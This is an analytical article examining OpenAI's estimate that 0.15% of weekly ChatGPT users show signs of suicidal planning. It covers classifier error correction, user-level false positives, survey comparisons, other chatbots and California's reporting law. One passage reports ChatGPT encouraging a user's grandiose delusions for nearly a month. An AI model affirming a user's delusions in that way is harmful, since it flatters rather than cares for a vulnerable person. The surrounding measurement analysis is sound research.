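A correction like this changed the results of *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), which used a language model to search 2,977 British police incident logs for signs that someone involved was vulnerable. The model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of incidents. After the researchers compared a sample of its labels with human judgements and adjusted for the errors, the estimate fell to 22.9%, with a margin of error from 19.4% to 26.7%. OpenAI's category is much rarer, so false alarms at the same rate would far outnumber the real cases.

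The correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates used in it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) warns that these rates must come from a large enough sample of the same kind of material, and that any uncertainty about them carries over into the result. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction also becomes unstable when the classifier is weak, because it then involves dividing by a number close to zero.

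Establishing such a high specificity would be the hard part for OpenAI. If reviewers read the conversations of 6,000 harmless users and found that the system had flagged none of them, they could be 95% confident only that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.05% of such users. With 80% sensitivity, the true number of people could still be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 million. Reviewers would need to read the conversations of 30,000 harmless users, again finding none flagged, to lower the limit to 0.01%.

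An easier way to estimate the true rate is to multiply the flagged rate by precision and divide by recall. Clinicians could read the conversations of 400 randomly chosen flagged users and estimate precision to within about five percentage points. OpenAI may well have done this, since it describes weighing precision against recall in a footnote. Recall is harder to measure because the users the system missed are scattered among the hundreds of millions it never flagged.

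When a detector has low recall, meaning it misses many real cases, the rate it reports can be almost meaningless. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a different kind of software, automated agents that carry out transactions for customers, and found that the language model checking their work caught only about a fifth of the known faults. Depending on the model's exact error rates, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of anywhere from 29% to 56%, and a reported rate of zero would give no information about how many faults there were.

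### From flagged conversations to flagged users

OpenAI's headline figure is a share of users, and errors build up when a system has several chances to make one about the same person. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless conversations, or one in 10,000. Someone with 20 conversations in a week then has this chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰ ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

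If all 800 million users had 20 harmless conversations a week, a system that correctly classified 99.99% of those conversations would still wrongly flag about 1.6 million users. That is 0.2% of users, more than the 0.15% OpenAI reported.

Most users probably have fewer than 20 conversations a week, since the 2.5 billion daily prompts mentioned earlier work out at about 22 messages per user per week. But the calculation comes out much the same if the system labels individual messages and counts anyone with at least one flag, in which case a false-flag rate of 0.01% per message would be enough.

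Real errors aren't independent, which makes the build-up of false positives smaller. If the system wrongly flags a crime writer's drafts, it will probably do so every day, but a user count includes that writer only once. Having several conversations to check also helps the system catch people who are at risk. If it recognises half of all suicidal conversations, it will catch about 88% of the people who have three of them, assuming its errors are independent. Counting by user therefore raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, most of all among heavy users.

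Phang and colleagues had a version of this problem because, in part of their study, a single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation, so longer conversations were more likely to contain a false alarm. They calculated an adjusted score, the chance of finding at least one flagged message in a fixed number drawn at random from the conversation. If the fixed number is ten, a conversation of 100 messages with one flag scores 0.1 instead of 1. With this score, the heaviest users looked somewhat less extreme, but the overall pattern held. The researchers kept the unadjusted scores in their main results because they are easier to interpret.

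They also summarised users differently, by the share of each person's conversations that contained a given sign. A novelist with one conversation in 50 wrongly flagged would score 2% on that measure, but would count among the 0.15% of users in OpenAI's October measure, as worded.

The build-up also makes trends hard to read. If people had twice as many conversations a week, nearly twice as many people would be falsely flagged, even if the software and the amount of distress stayed the same. Error rates measured on conversations can't be used directly to correct a count of users, either. *Catching One in Five* makes the same point about its own figures, which mix error rates for one unit with fault rates for another, so it treats the result as a rough guide.

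### A fuller method from Pinterest

Pinterest's engineers have published the kind of detail that OpenAI left out. Every day, they estimate the share of views on the site that go to content breaking a given rule. A random sample would contain very few violations, so they use an automated risk score to sample more of the suspicious posts, then give those posts less weight in the estimate to correct for this. Posts with low scores can still be selected, so the method can also find violations that the score missed. In three policy areas, the method raised the share of violations in the sample by six to 11 times.

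A language model then labels the sampled posts according to a written policy. Before using a new measure, Dobi and colleagues compare the model's labels with the majority decision of three human reviewers, and they have people keep checking a random subsample afterwards. They give each estimate a 95% confidence interval and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. By that rule, OpenAI would need to correct a rate of 0.15% once its system wrongly flagged 0.015% of users, or about one in 6,700.

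Even with perfect labels, the estimate's precision also depends on sample size. If OpenAI had checked a random 10,000 users, it would have found about 15 in the category, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.07% to 0.23%. With 100,000 users, it would be 0.13% to 0.17%, or about 1.0 to 1.4 million people. If OpenAI ran its system on everyone's conversations, there would be no sampling error, only labelling errors.

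Pinterest's method has limits as a model for OpenAI. It measures views, and Dobi and colleagues left the share of users who see harmful content to future work, suggesting that one could sample users first and then what each of them saw. They explain the method in enough detail for readers to check it, but keep Pinterest's actual rates confidential. OpenAI publishes its results, but readers can't check how it measured them.

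### Calls for trend data and outside checks

Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, published an opinion article in the New York Times the day after OpenAI's post, as Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted in a blog post. Adler objected that OpenAI had given no earlier rates for comparison, and he wanted the company to report such figures on a regular schedule. He argued that the public needed proof that ChatGPT was getting safer rather than just OpenAI's word.

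Casey Newton made a similar request in Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. He welcomed the research and hoped OpenAI would publish updated figures in six months or a year, so that people could see whether its changes had reduced the harms it was tracking. Newton also interviewed Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In the published remarks, Heidecke discusses making it easier to reach a crisis line or an emergency contact and letting ChatGPT draw on past conversations, but he doesn't mention trend data. More than a year has now passed, and OpenAI has not published a second rate for all users.

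The simplest way to compare a second rate with the first would be to run the old and new systems on the same week of conversations and publish both results. Since May 2026, ChatGPT has used summaries of earlier conversations to judge risk. If OpenAI also used these summaries to count people, the total could include users whose individual messages look harmless.

Outsiders can already check single cases. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in grandiose delusions for nearly a month, and he gave Adler his transcripts, which ran to more than a million words. When Adler analysed them, OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages (Adler, 2025, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*). Donated transcripts can expose faults like these, but measuring how common they are takes a random sample of users, which only OpenAI can draw.

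Privacy is the best argument against an outside audit. People tell ChatGPT things they have told nobody else, and few would expect a panel of clinicians to read them. The Ash researchers addressed this by using conversations without names from people who had agreed to share them for research, but acknowledged that these people may differ from other users. An audit of ChatGPT would also need a far larger sample than theirs. At a rate of 0.15%, a random sample of 600 users would include about one person in the category, and finding 100 such people would require around 67,000 users. Pinterest's sampling method would reduce that number considerably. OpenAI could also publish its taxonomy and measured error rates without sharing any conversations.

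Regulation may produce some of this information. According to Krishnan and colleagues, a California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbot operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and to report to the state every year from July 2027. It's unclear how far the law applies to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, or whether a company could comply by reporting a percentage without error rates.

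## How the figure compares with surveys, helplines and other chatbots

SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction, surveyed more than 60,000 people aged 12 and over and estimated that 5.3% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide at some time in 2025. That is about 35 times the 0.15% OpenAI gave for ChatGPT, but OpenAI looked for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. SAMHSA's estimate that 1.8% of adults made a suicide plan is closer to what OpenAI measured, though it also covers a whole year.

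### Survey rates and their time windows

Surveys give different rates partly because they ask different questions. The CDC's *Suicidal Thoughts and Knowing Someone Who Died by Suicide Among Adults* also reports 5.3%, from an online survey of 7,046 American adults in late 2023. It asked whether they had seriously thought about trying to kill themselves in the past 12 months. *Suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and non-suicidal self-harm*, by Butt, Randall and colleagues, reports 6.7% among people aged 16 to 74 in England. Interviewers there asked about thoughts of taking one's life "even though you would not actually do it", which makes it easier to say yes. *Suicidal ideation, suicide plans and suicide attempts among Australian adults* reports a rate of only 3.3%.

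A survey about the past week or two makes a better comparison. *Depression mediates the association of healthy sleep patterns with suicidal ideation* (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 5,978 American adults to a standard depression questionnaire. The last question asks how often in the past two weeks they have been bothered by thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. 162 people (2.7%) reported having such thoughts.

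The 2.7% figure has several weaknesses. The answers date from 2005 to 2008, and the researchers excluded nearly 2,000 people who took sleeping pills, a group that probably has more suicidal thoughts than average. The figure is also a raw share of the sample, which over-represented Hispanic people, who were more likely to report such thoughts. Adjusting for ethnic make-up alone lowers it to about 2.3%. The question was also broad. It covered passive wishes to be dead and thoughts of self-harm without any wish to die.

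| Survey | Period | Thoughts | Plan | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2025 (SAMHSA) | Past year | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| US adolescents aged 12 to 17, 2025 (SAMHSA) | Past year | 10.3% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| England, ages 16 to 74, 2023/4 (Butt and colleagues) | Past year | 6.7% | – | 1.0% |
| Australian adults, 2020–22 | Past year | 3.3% | 1.2% of men, 1.1% of women | – |
| US adults, 2005–08 (Yang and colleagues) | Past two weeks | 2.7% | – | – |

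Rates of suicidal thoughts vary greatly by age and country. American adolescents are about twice as likely as adults to report serious thoughts of suicide, and nearly three times as likely to report a plan. In the school surveys used in *Temporal trends and patterns in suicidal ideation among adolescents in 23 countries*, 11.7% of adolescents in Benin had suicidal ideation in 2016, compared with 20.8% in Seychelles in 2015. ChatGPT has users of many ages all over the world, so no single survey describes the population they come from.

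### A worked comparison

The calculation below uses American survey rates to estimate how many people with a suicidal plan or intent would have to tell ChatGPT about it to produce a rate of 0.15%.

1. *Thoughts in a given week.* Anyone who has suicidal thoughts in a two-week period has them in at least one of the two weeks. The average weekly rate is therefore somewhere between half the two-week rate and all of it, or 1.4% to 2.7%. Assume 2%.
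2. *Plans or intent.* In the US survey, 4.9 million adults made a plan during the year and 13.9 million had serious thoughts, a ratio of 35%. The Australian ratio is the same. In a single week it should be lower, because planning comes and goes and because the two-week question picks up many people with only passive thoughts. Assume 10%, which makes 0.2% of all adults.
3. *Use of ChatGPT.* At the 10% adoption rate that Chatterji and colleagues estimated, 100,000 adults include 10,000 users. If they are like everyone else, 20 of them have a plan or intent in a given week.
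4. *Telling ChatGPT.* At OpenAI's rate, 15 of those 10,000 users have a conversation with explicit signs of planning or intent. So 15 out of 20, or 75%, would have to tell ChatGPT that week.

The 10% in the third step doesn't affect the result. With twice as many users, there would be 40 people with a plan or intent and 30 conversations to account for, which is still 75%. But if people with suicidal plans were twice as likely as others to use ChatGPT, the 10,000 users would include about 40 of them, and only 38% would have to tell ChatGPT about their plans to account for the 15 conversations.

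The weakest assumption is the 10% in the second step, because none of these surveys measures it. The answer changes a lot with it:

| People with recent thoughts who have a plan or intent that week | Share of all users | Share who would have to tell ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 150%, which is impossible |
| 10% | 0.2% | 75% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 38% |
| 35% | 0.7% | 21% |

The yearly rate of planning gives a rough check on which row is realistic. If 0.7% of adults are planning suicide in any given week, but only 1.8% do so in a year, each of them must spend an average of 20 weeks of the year planning:

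0.7 ÷ 1.8 × 52 ≈ 20 weeks

At 0.2%, the average is about six weeks. Suicidal crises can last a long time or recur, but an average of 20 weeks seems high, so the upper rows look more likely than the bottom one. In the upper rows, most people with a plan would have to tell ChatGPT about it within the week.

So by OpenAI's own criteria, 0.15% isn't obviously low, and it may well be high. It could be high for several reasons, and more than one may apply. Some people with intent have no plan, and the 1.8% leaves them out. OpenAI counted signs of "potential" planning, while a survey counts only people who would say they had a plan. Some conversations may be about plans from years ago, and some flags will be false alarms.

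ChatGPT's users may also be at higher risk than the average adult. If they planned suicide at the adolescents' yearly rate of 5.1%, and everyone planning it told ChatGPT, the planning would need to last only a week and a half on average to produce 0.15%. Risk is higher still among people looking for help. In *Suicidal Ideation Across the Lifespan Among Commercially Insured Outpatients*, 18.6% of 189,225 people starting mental health care reported suicidal thoughts in the past two weeks, about seven times the rate in the sleep study. A modest number of people like them among ChatGPT's users would be enough to raise the overall rate.

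### Why the rate says little about cause

None of this shows that ChatGPT causes suicidal thinking. People had such thoughts at these rates long before it existed, since the two-week survey ended in 2008 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Any service with 800 million weekly users will have many who are suicidal, and some of them will write about it if they can type anything they want.

National trends don't point to a large effect either, at least among young Americans. SAMHSA found that serious thoughts of suicide, plans and attempts all became less common between 2021 and 2025 among both 12- to 17-year-olds and 18- to 25-year-olds. In England the rate of suicidal thoughts rose from 3.8% in 2000 to 6.7% in 2023/4, but most of that period was before ChatGPT's release.

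The rate can't rule out harm, though. If conversations with ChatGPT had brought on suicidal planning in 1% of the 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people in a single week. Without them, the rate would have been 0.1485%, which still rounds to 0.15%. If ChatGPT had talked a similar number of people out of a plan, that would be just as hard to detect. National surveys aren't precise enough to pick up an effect of that size, and many other things affect their results. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would take research that follows users over time or compares them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

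### Whom people tell

The worked comparison depends on how readily people talk about suicide, and most of the evidence on that is about telling other people rather than chatbots. *Disclosure of suicidal ideation and behaviours* (2023) combined 94 studies with more than a million participants and found that 45.9% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour had told someone. Among people with suicidal thoughts in the past month, the estimate is 38%, according to one of its researchers in Healthed's *Most people thinking about suicide don’t tell anyone*.

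Studies differ widely on how many people with suicidal thoughts tell someone. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,074 people in five states who had thought about suicide at some point in their lives, and found that 75.6% had told someone. Only about a third of those had told a mental health professional. Telling a friend, partner or relative was more common. In *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of those with suicidal thoughts had told nobody, and they were more likely than the others to have few social contacts.

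Of American adults with serious thoughts of suicide, 50.3% received mental health treatment during the year, but only 26.1% of those without health insurance did, according to SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026).

People who talk about suicidal thoughts may still hide a plan or an attempt. *Initial Suicide‐Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation* covers 259 people who had told someone about suicidal thoughts or behaviour, 56 of whom had mentioned the thoughts but hidden a plan or an attempt. Anyone who did the same with ChatGPT would not be counted in the 0.15%.

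#### People who died by suicide

*The communication of suicidal intentions*, by Pompili, Murri and colleagues, combined 36 studies of 14,601 people who had died by suicide and found that 44.5% had communicated their intention beforehand. The true share is probably higher, partly because researchers can count only what someone noticed and later reported. In the seven studies with a comparison group, the odds of having communicated suicidal intent were nearly five times as high among people who died by suicide. Telling someone is therefore a warning sign, but Pompili and colleagues concluded that it was not accurate enough to predict who would die.

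The same limit applies to OpenAI's weekly estimate of 1.2 million people. In Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, gives a worldwide total of 720,000 suicides for 2023, or about 14,000 a week. Even if all of those people had told ChatGPT of their plans in their last week, they would make up about 1% of the 1.2 million.

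#### Whether people tell chatbots more

Freedenthal suspects that people disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots more readily than to humans, but she offers this as a question for research and gives no data. One of her readers, who had lost a partner to suicide, valued being able to tell ChatGPT she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. This fits with *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a guide for AI companies and clinicians, which lists fear of involuntary hospital treatment among the reasons people keep suicidal thoughts from professionals, along with stigma, cost and distrust of institutions.

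Surveys offer some indirect support. Butt and colleagues note that people in England generally reported more suicidal thoughts, attempts and self-harm when they typed their answers into a laptop than when they spoke to the interviewer. The review of 94 studies also found that disclosure was higher in writing online than out loud, though it is unclear from the summary whether this means telling other people or answering the researchers.

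People may well tell ChatGPT things, then, that they would not say to a person. But answering a survey that nobody will act on differs from talking to a chatbot that replies and remembers. Most disclosure studies also measure whether people have ever told anyone, while OpenAI's rate counts only people who told ChatGPT that week. A direct test would be to ask the same group of people whom they had told in the past month, with chatbots among the possible answers.

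### Helpline contacts are not flagged users

Totals from crisis lines such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the United Kingdom are hard to compare directly with OpenAI's figure because they usually count contacts, meaning calls, texts or online chats. Someone who calls on three nights in a week makes three contacts, and because callers can stay anonymous, a helpline often can't tell how many people it has heard from. OpenAI counts the same person only once in a given week, however many conversations they have.

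Helpline callers also differ from ChatGPT users. Some contact a helpline because they are lonely or worried about a friend, and have no suicidal thoughts themselves. Anyone who calls has decided to ask a crisis service for help, while a ChatGPT user may mention a suicidal plan during a conversation about debt.

A hypothetical helpline could report 160,000 contacts a week, matching the earlier illustrative figure for American ChatGPT users, yet hear from far fewer suicidal people. If each caller rang twice a week on average, the contacts would come from 80,000 people. If half of those people were suicidal, the comparable number would be 40,000, a quarter of the ChatGPT figure.

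Asking suicidal people where they went for help is more informative. Butt and colleagues did this with adults in England who had ever attempted suicide. After their most recent attempt, 51.6% had sought help, most often from friends, family or neighbours (27.3%) or a family doctor (25.6%). Only 9.0% of women and 2.7% of men had tried a telephone or crisis helpline, as had 1.1% of people aged 55 and over. Some of these attempts were probably decades ago, before people could text a helpline or chat to one online. Still, helplines hear from a small minority of people at serious risk, so comparing 0.15% with their totals does little to show whether it is high or low.

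### Rates from other chatbots

Other chatbots would make the best comparison, if companies measured the same thing. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses a classifier on its website to decide when to show a banner with crisis resources. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, the classifier flags possible suicidal ideation and also fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm. Flagging fiction makes sense for a banner, since showing one to a novelist does little harm, but a rate based on those flags would also count people writing fiction. The post gives Claude's scores on safety tests but not how often users bring up suicide.

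In an earlier study of emotional conversations, Anthropic made the opposite choice about fiction and excluded requests to write content, after a pilot found many of them. The study used a random sample of 4,459,238 conversations with Claude from two weeks in April 2025 (Anthropic's appendix describes the method) and looked at coaching, counselling, companionship and relationship advice. In coaching and counselling, Claude resisted what the user wanted in less than 10% of conversations, typically for safety reasons such as refusing to support self-harm (Anthropic). This figure counts refusals, so it would miss most people with suicidal thoughts, who ask for nothing that Claude would need to refuse.

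The researchers accepted their labels once people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of them. That level of agreement may be good enough for sorting common types of conversation, but it would be far too loose for something as rare as suicidal planning. Anthropic has also measured "disempowerment", as The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports. This covers conversations that could weaken a user's grip on reality or their own values. None of OpenAI's three categories is a direct equivalent.

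The study of the mental health chatbot Ash does give a rate, 1.0% of conversations by the clinicians' count.

| Chatbot | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| Ash | Suicidal thoughts or self-injury, as judged by clinicians | Conversations | 1.0% |
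| Claude | Possible suicidal ideation, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm | Conversations that bring up the banner | Not in Anthropic's post |

Ash's rate is 20 times ChatGPT's rate for messages, but Ash's is for conversations, which contain many messages and are counted if they include even one sign. One would also expect a higher rate from a mental health chatbot, and the difference doesn't mean either chatbot is safer.

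Saltz and Leibowicz compared the policies of six AI companies as of February 2026, and the policies differ in what they cover. Google's policy for Gemini concerns prompts likely to involve self-harm, which Gemini answers with crisis resources. Meta offers developers a tool that can block responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. A count from Google's system would therefore mostly reflect what users type, while a count from Meta's could reflect what a model writes.

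Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their guide for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, attended by more than 50 people from AI companies, mental health organisations and elsewhere. They found that the industry had no agreed way to identify suicidal thoughts, or to report measurements while protecting users' privacy. Companies were largely working on these problems alone, and legal and competitive worries limited what they shared.

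### The counts California will require

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to refer users who express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm to a crisis service, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first report should cover 2026. They must also describe how they detect and respond to suicidal ideation, and the office must post data from the reports online.

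The result will be a count of notices, which could vary greatly with a chatbot's design. If ChatGPT showed a notice after every message with any sign of suicidal ideation or intent, the earlier estimate of 8.75 million such messages a week would mean about 455 million notices a year worldwide. A company that showed the notice once per conversation would report far fewer for the same users. If a company lowered its threshold for showing the notice as a precaution, it would report more and might look worse as a result.

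The reports also won't include the number of users or conversations, which a reader would need to turn the count into a rate. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22603* requires them to include "only the information listed", which doesn't cover either number, and bars identifying information about users. A company could publish its user total elsewhere, but nobody could work out from the report how many people had received the notices.

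SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT, though this isn't settled. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do as well as how people use it, though OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT isn't meant for companionship.

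Anthropic, whose Claude is also a general chatbot, has published a crisis protocol of the kind SB 243 requires. Anthropic uses the law's phrase "evidence-based methods" to describe how it judges suicide risk, which suggests it is at least preparing for the law to apply to Claude.

Another California bill from 2026, AB 1988, would add a second annual report. It would also stop a chatbot from replying after a credible sign of a crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill, arguing that its definition of a companion chatbot, which comes from existing law, is too broad.

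## What the figure says about using ChatGPT as a therapist

Articles about chatbots and mental health often cite OpenAI's estimate to show how many people turn to ChatGPT for care. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a story by NPR, describes Americans using general chatbots for mental health support, and in the next paragraph gives the number of people a week who express suicidal plans or intent. In Speaking of Suicide, Freedenthal cites the 1.2 million figure and writes that general chatbots are among the largest providers of mental health support in the United States, perhaps the largest. Neither article equates the two groups, but readers could easily infer that more than a million people use ChatGPT as a therapist because that many talk to it about suicide each week.

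People may well be using ChatGPT as a therapist, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show that they are. Using it that way means going to it for the continuing emotional support or treatment that a therapist would give. OpenAI counted users who had at least one conversation in a week that showed signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It didn't measure how often they came back, what they wanted, or who else was helping them.

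### What one conversation can mean

OpenAI's estimate counts people who mention a suicidal plan to ChatGPT in a given week, whether or not they use it as a therapist. It would include someone who sends a single message about a plan in the middle of the night, someone who asks whether a doctor would have to report their plan, and someone who mentions a plan while asking for help with a resignation letter. It would also include a woman who mentions a plan after talking to ChatGPT about her depression every evening for months. Of these four, only she is using ChatGPT much as she would use a therapist.

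Even people who regularly use chatbots for their mental health may not think of them as therapists. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) is based on interviews with 18 American adults who were already using chatbots at least once a week for their mental or emotional health. All of them used general-purpose chatbots, although the study was also open to users of specialised ones. The researchers noted what role the chatbot played for each person, and the possible roles included tool, confidant, coach and journal as well as therapist.

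*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how closely suicidal thoughts are linked to regular use of AI for mental health. It reports a survey of 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, conducted through a commercial online panel in October 2025. At least 120 of the 328 people who had thought about suicide in the past year (37%) used AI for their mental health in a typical week. That share was no higher than expected given their other characteristics, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. But their odds of being heavy users were 2.4 times as high as other people's. Heavy use meant every day, five or six days a week for at least half an hour, or three or four days a week for at least an hour.

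Some of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate almost certainly use ChatGPT as a therapist. The survey can't show how many, because it included only 99 heavy users and the researchers didn't ask whether people had told the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts.

The figure also misses everyone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist and never mentions suicide, which is probably the larger error. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, a group that represents 42.8 million people. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 16.6% of those who had done so did it at least weekly:

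42.8 million × 0.192 × 0.166 ≈ 1.4 million

That number, for one age group in one country, is higher than OpenAI's worldwide total for suicidal planning or intent. It covers all chatbots, not just ChatGPT, and is rough because it rests on the answers of about 30 weekly users. Asking for advice every week also isn't necessarily therapy.

### Personal conversations in ChatGPT's usage data

The largest study of what people type into ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Chatterji and colleagues. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes it as an analysis of 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans, but *What ChatGPT Users Want* gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

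David Deming, a Harvard economist who co-wrote the study, explains the method in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*. OpenAI's GPT-5 assigned each message to one of 24 topics. The researchers also gave it the ten preceding messages, because a single message is often unclear and some people keep everything in one long conversation. They checked GPT-5's labels against people's judgements of messages from a separate collection called WildChat, but did not read the messages in their own sample.

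"Relationships and Personal Reflection" made up 1.9% of messages. Deming contrasts this with a Harvard Business Review article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article drew on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people are more likely to write about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than one that helped with a recipe. Deming is right that therapy is far from the top use of ChatGPT by number of messages. His co-authors at OpenAI called it "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

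United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* goes further and lists as a myth the idea that AI is becoming people's therapist and companion. The 1.9% can't show that this is a myth, for two reasons. First, it leaves out some emotional conversations. Each message could have only one topic, and "Health, Fitness, Beauty or Self-Care" was a separate one. A question about how to calm down before a job interview, or whether poor sleep is a sign of depression, could easily be counted there instead.

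OpenAI also sorted messages by purpose and classed 11% as "Expressing", which usually involves personal reflection, exploration or play. That category is too broad to measure emotional support, and it also excludes some relevant messages, such as a grieving person's request for advice, which counts as "Asking". Anthropic's estimate of emotional support is lower, at 2.9% of Claude conversations, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

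The second reason is that 1.9% is a share of messages, and ChatGPT handles an enormous number of them. At 2.5 billion a day, it comes to about 330 million messages a week on relationships and personal reflection. How many people send them depends on how many each person sends:

| Such messages per person per week | People | Share of 700 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67 million | 9.5% |
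| 20 | 17 million | 2.4% |
| 50 | 6.7 million | 1.0% |
| 277 | 1.2 million | 0.17% |

The 700 million is OpenAI's user total at the time of the study. The number of people could be as low as 1.2 million only if each sent about 40 of these messages a day. Many of the senders aren't looking for anything like therapy, and some want advice on what to text after a first date.

OpenAI has since begun regularly publishing usage data in a series called Signals. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the first release used 100,000 conversations with identifying details removed, and found that work-related messages made up a steadily shrinking share of consumer use between July 2024 and December 2025. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) says the series covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans but excludes business and education accounts.

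The shift away from work had already appeared in the earlier study, where 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Deming writes that more than two-thirds of the growth in personal use came from existing users, who sent relatively more personal messages the longer they stayed. This trend isn't evidence that people confide more in ChatGPT the longer they use it, because personal use also includes things like homework and recipes.

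### What surveys find

Surveys count people, so they are a better guide to how many people use chatbots this way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026. Pew asked whether they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 10% said yes. That is roughly 26 million people, or 20% of those who use chatbots. Only 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship.

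KFF, an American health policy organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults at almost the same time and found a higher share, with 16% having used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health (KFF, 2026). Of all adults surveyed, 11% had used it to look up symptoms or general information, 11% to get advice or coping skills, and 9% to talk through personal concerns, "like a conversation with a companion". That last use is the closest of KFF's categories to therapy, and its share nearly matches Pew's 10%.

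Other surveys give much higher numbers. A George Mason University survey of 507 adults put the share at 53.6%, according to Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress*. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, found that about 30% had used a self-guided digital tool for their mental health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *3 in 10 adults turn to digital mental health tools*. NPR cites the 30% in its story about ChatGPT, but that figure includes people who used dedicated apps. Nearly half of the 30%, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, had used a general chatbot.

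| Survey | People surveyed | Type of use | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues) | 5,119 US adults | Emotional support or advice | Ever | 10% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | Talking through mental health concerns | Past year | 9% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults | Any mental health information or advice | Past year | 16% |
| Bipartisan Policy Center (Becker's Behavioral Health) | 1,000 registered US voters | General chatbot for mental health | Ever | About 15% |
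| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | Ever | 19.2% |
| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49 | Discussing or dealing with mental health concerns | Typical week | 35% |
| George Mason (Open Minds) | 507 US adults | Managing stress, anxiety or other needs | Current use | 53.6% |

If KFF's numbers are right, the weekly figure of 35% can't be right for the country as a whole. KFF found that 28% of adults under 30, and 18% of those aged 30 to 49, had used AI for mental health in the past year, and a weekly share can't be higher than a yearly one. Ueda and colleagues say their sample isn't nationally representative. Their respondents had signed up to take surveys online, and 70% had seen a mental health professional at some point. The researchers also defined mental health concerns broadly enough to include personal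 difficulties. The George Mason question is even broader, since a person could "manage stress" by asking ChatGPT to plan a busy week.

The most believable estimate is therefore that about one in ten American adults use AI for emotional support, and about one in five people under 30. Figures for other countries are scarcer. An estimated 8% of British adults use AI for "emotional purposes" each week, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which 35% of the British public used language models at least weekly for any purpose, and notes that there are few estimates of social and emotional use.

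This kind of use seems to be growing among young people, though perhaps less than the headline comparison suggests. McBain and colleagues compare their 19.2% with 13.1% in their earlier survey and describe a rise of almost half in a year. They date the earlier survey to 2024, but according to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, which reported it, the researchers collected the answers in February and March 2025, only about nine months before the second survey. The earlier question asked about feeling sad, angry or nervous. The new one added "stressed", which may have raised the figure because many teenagers feel stressed.

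#### How users rate the help they get

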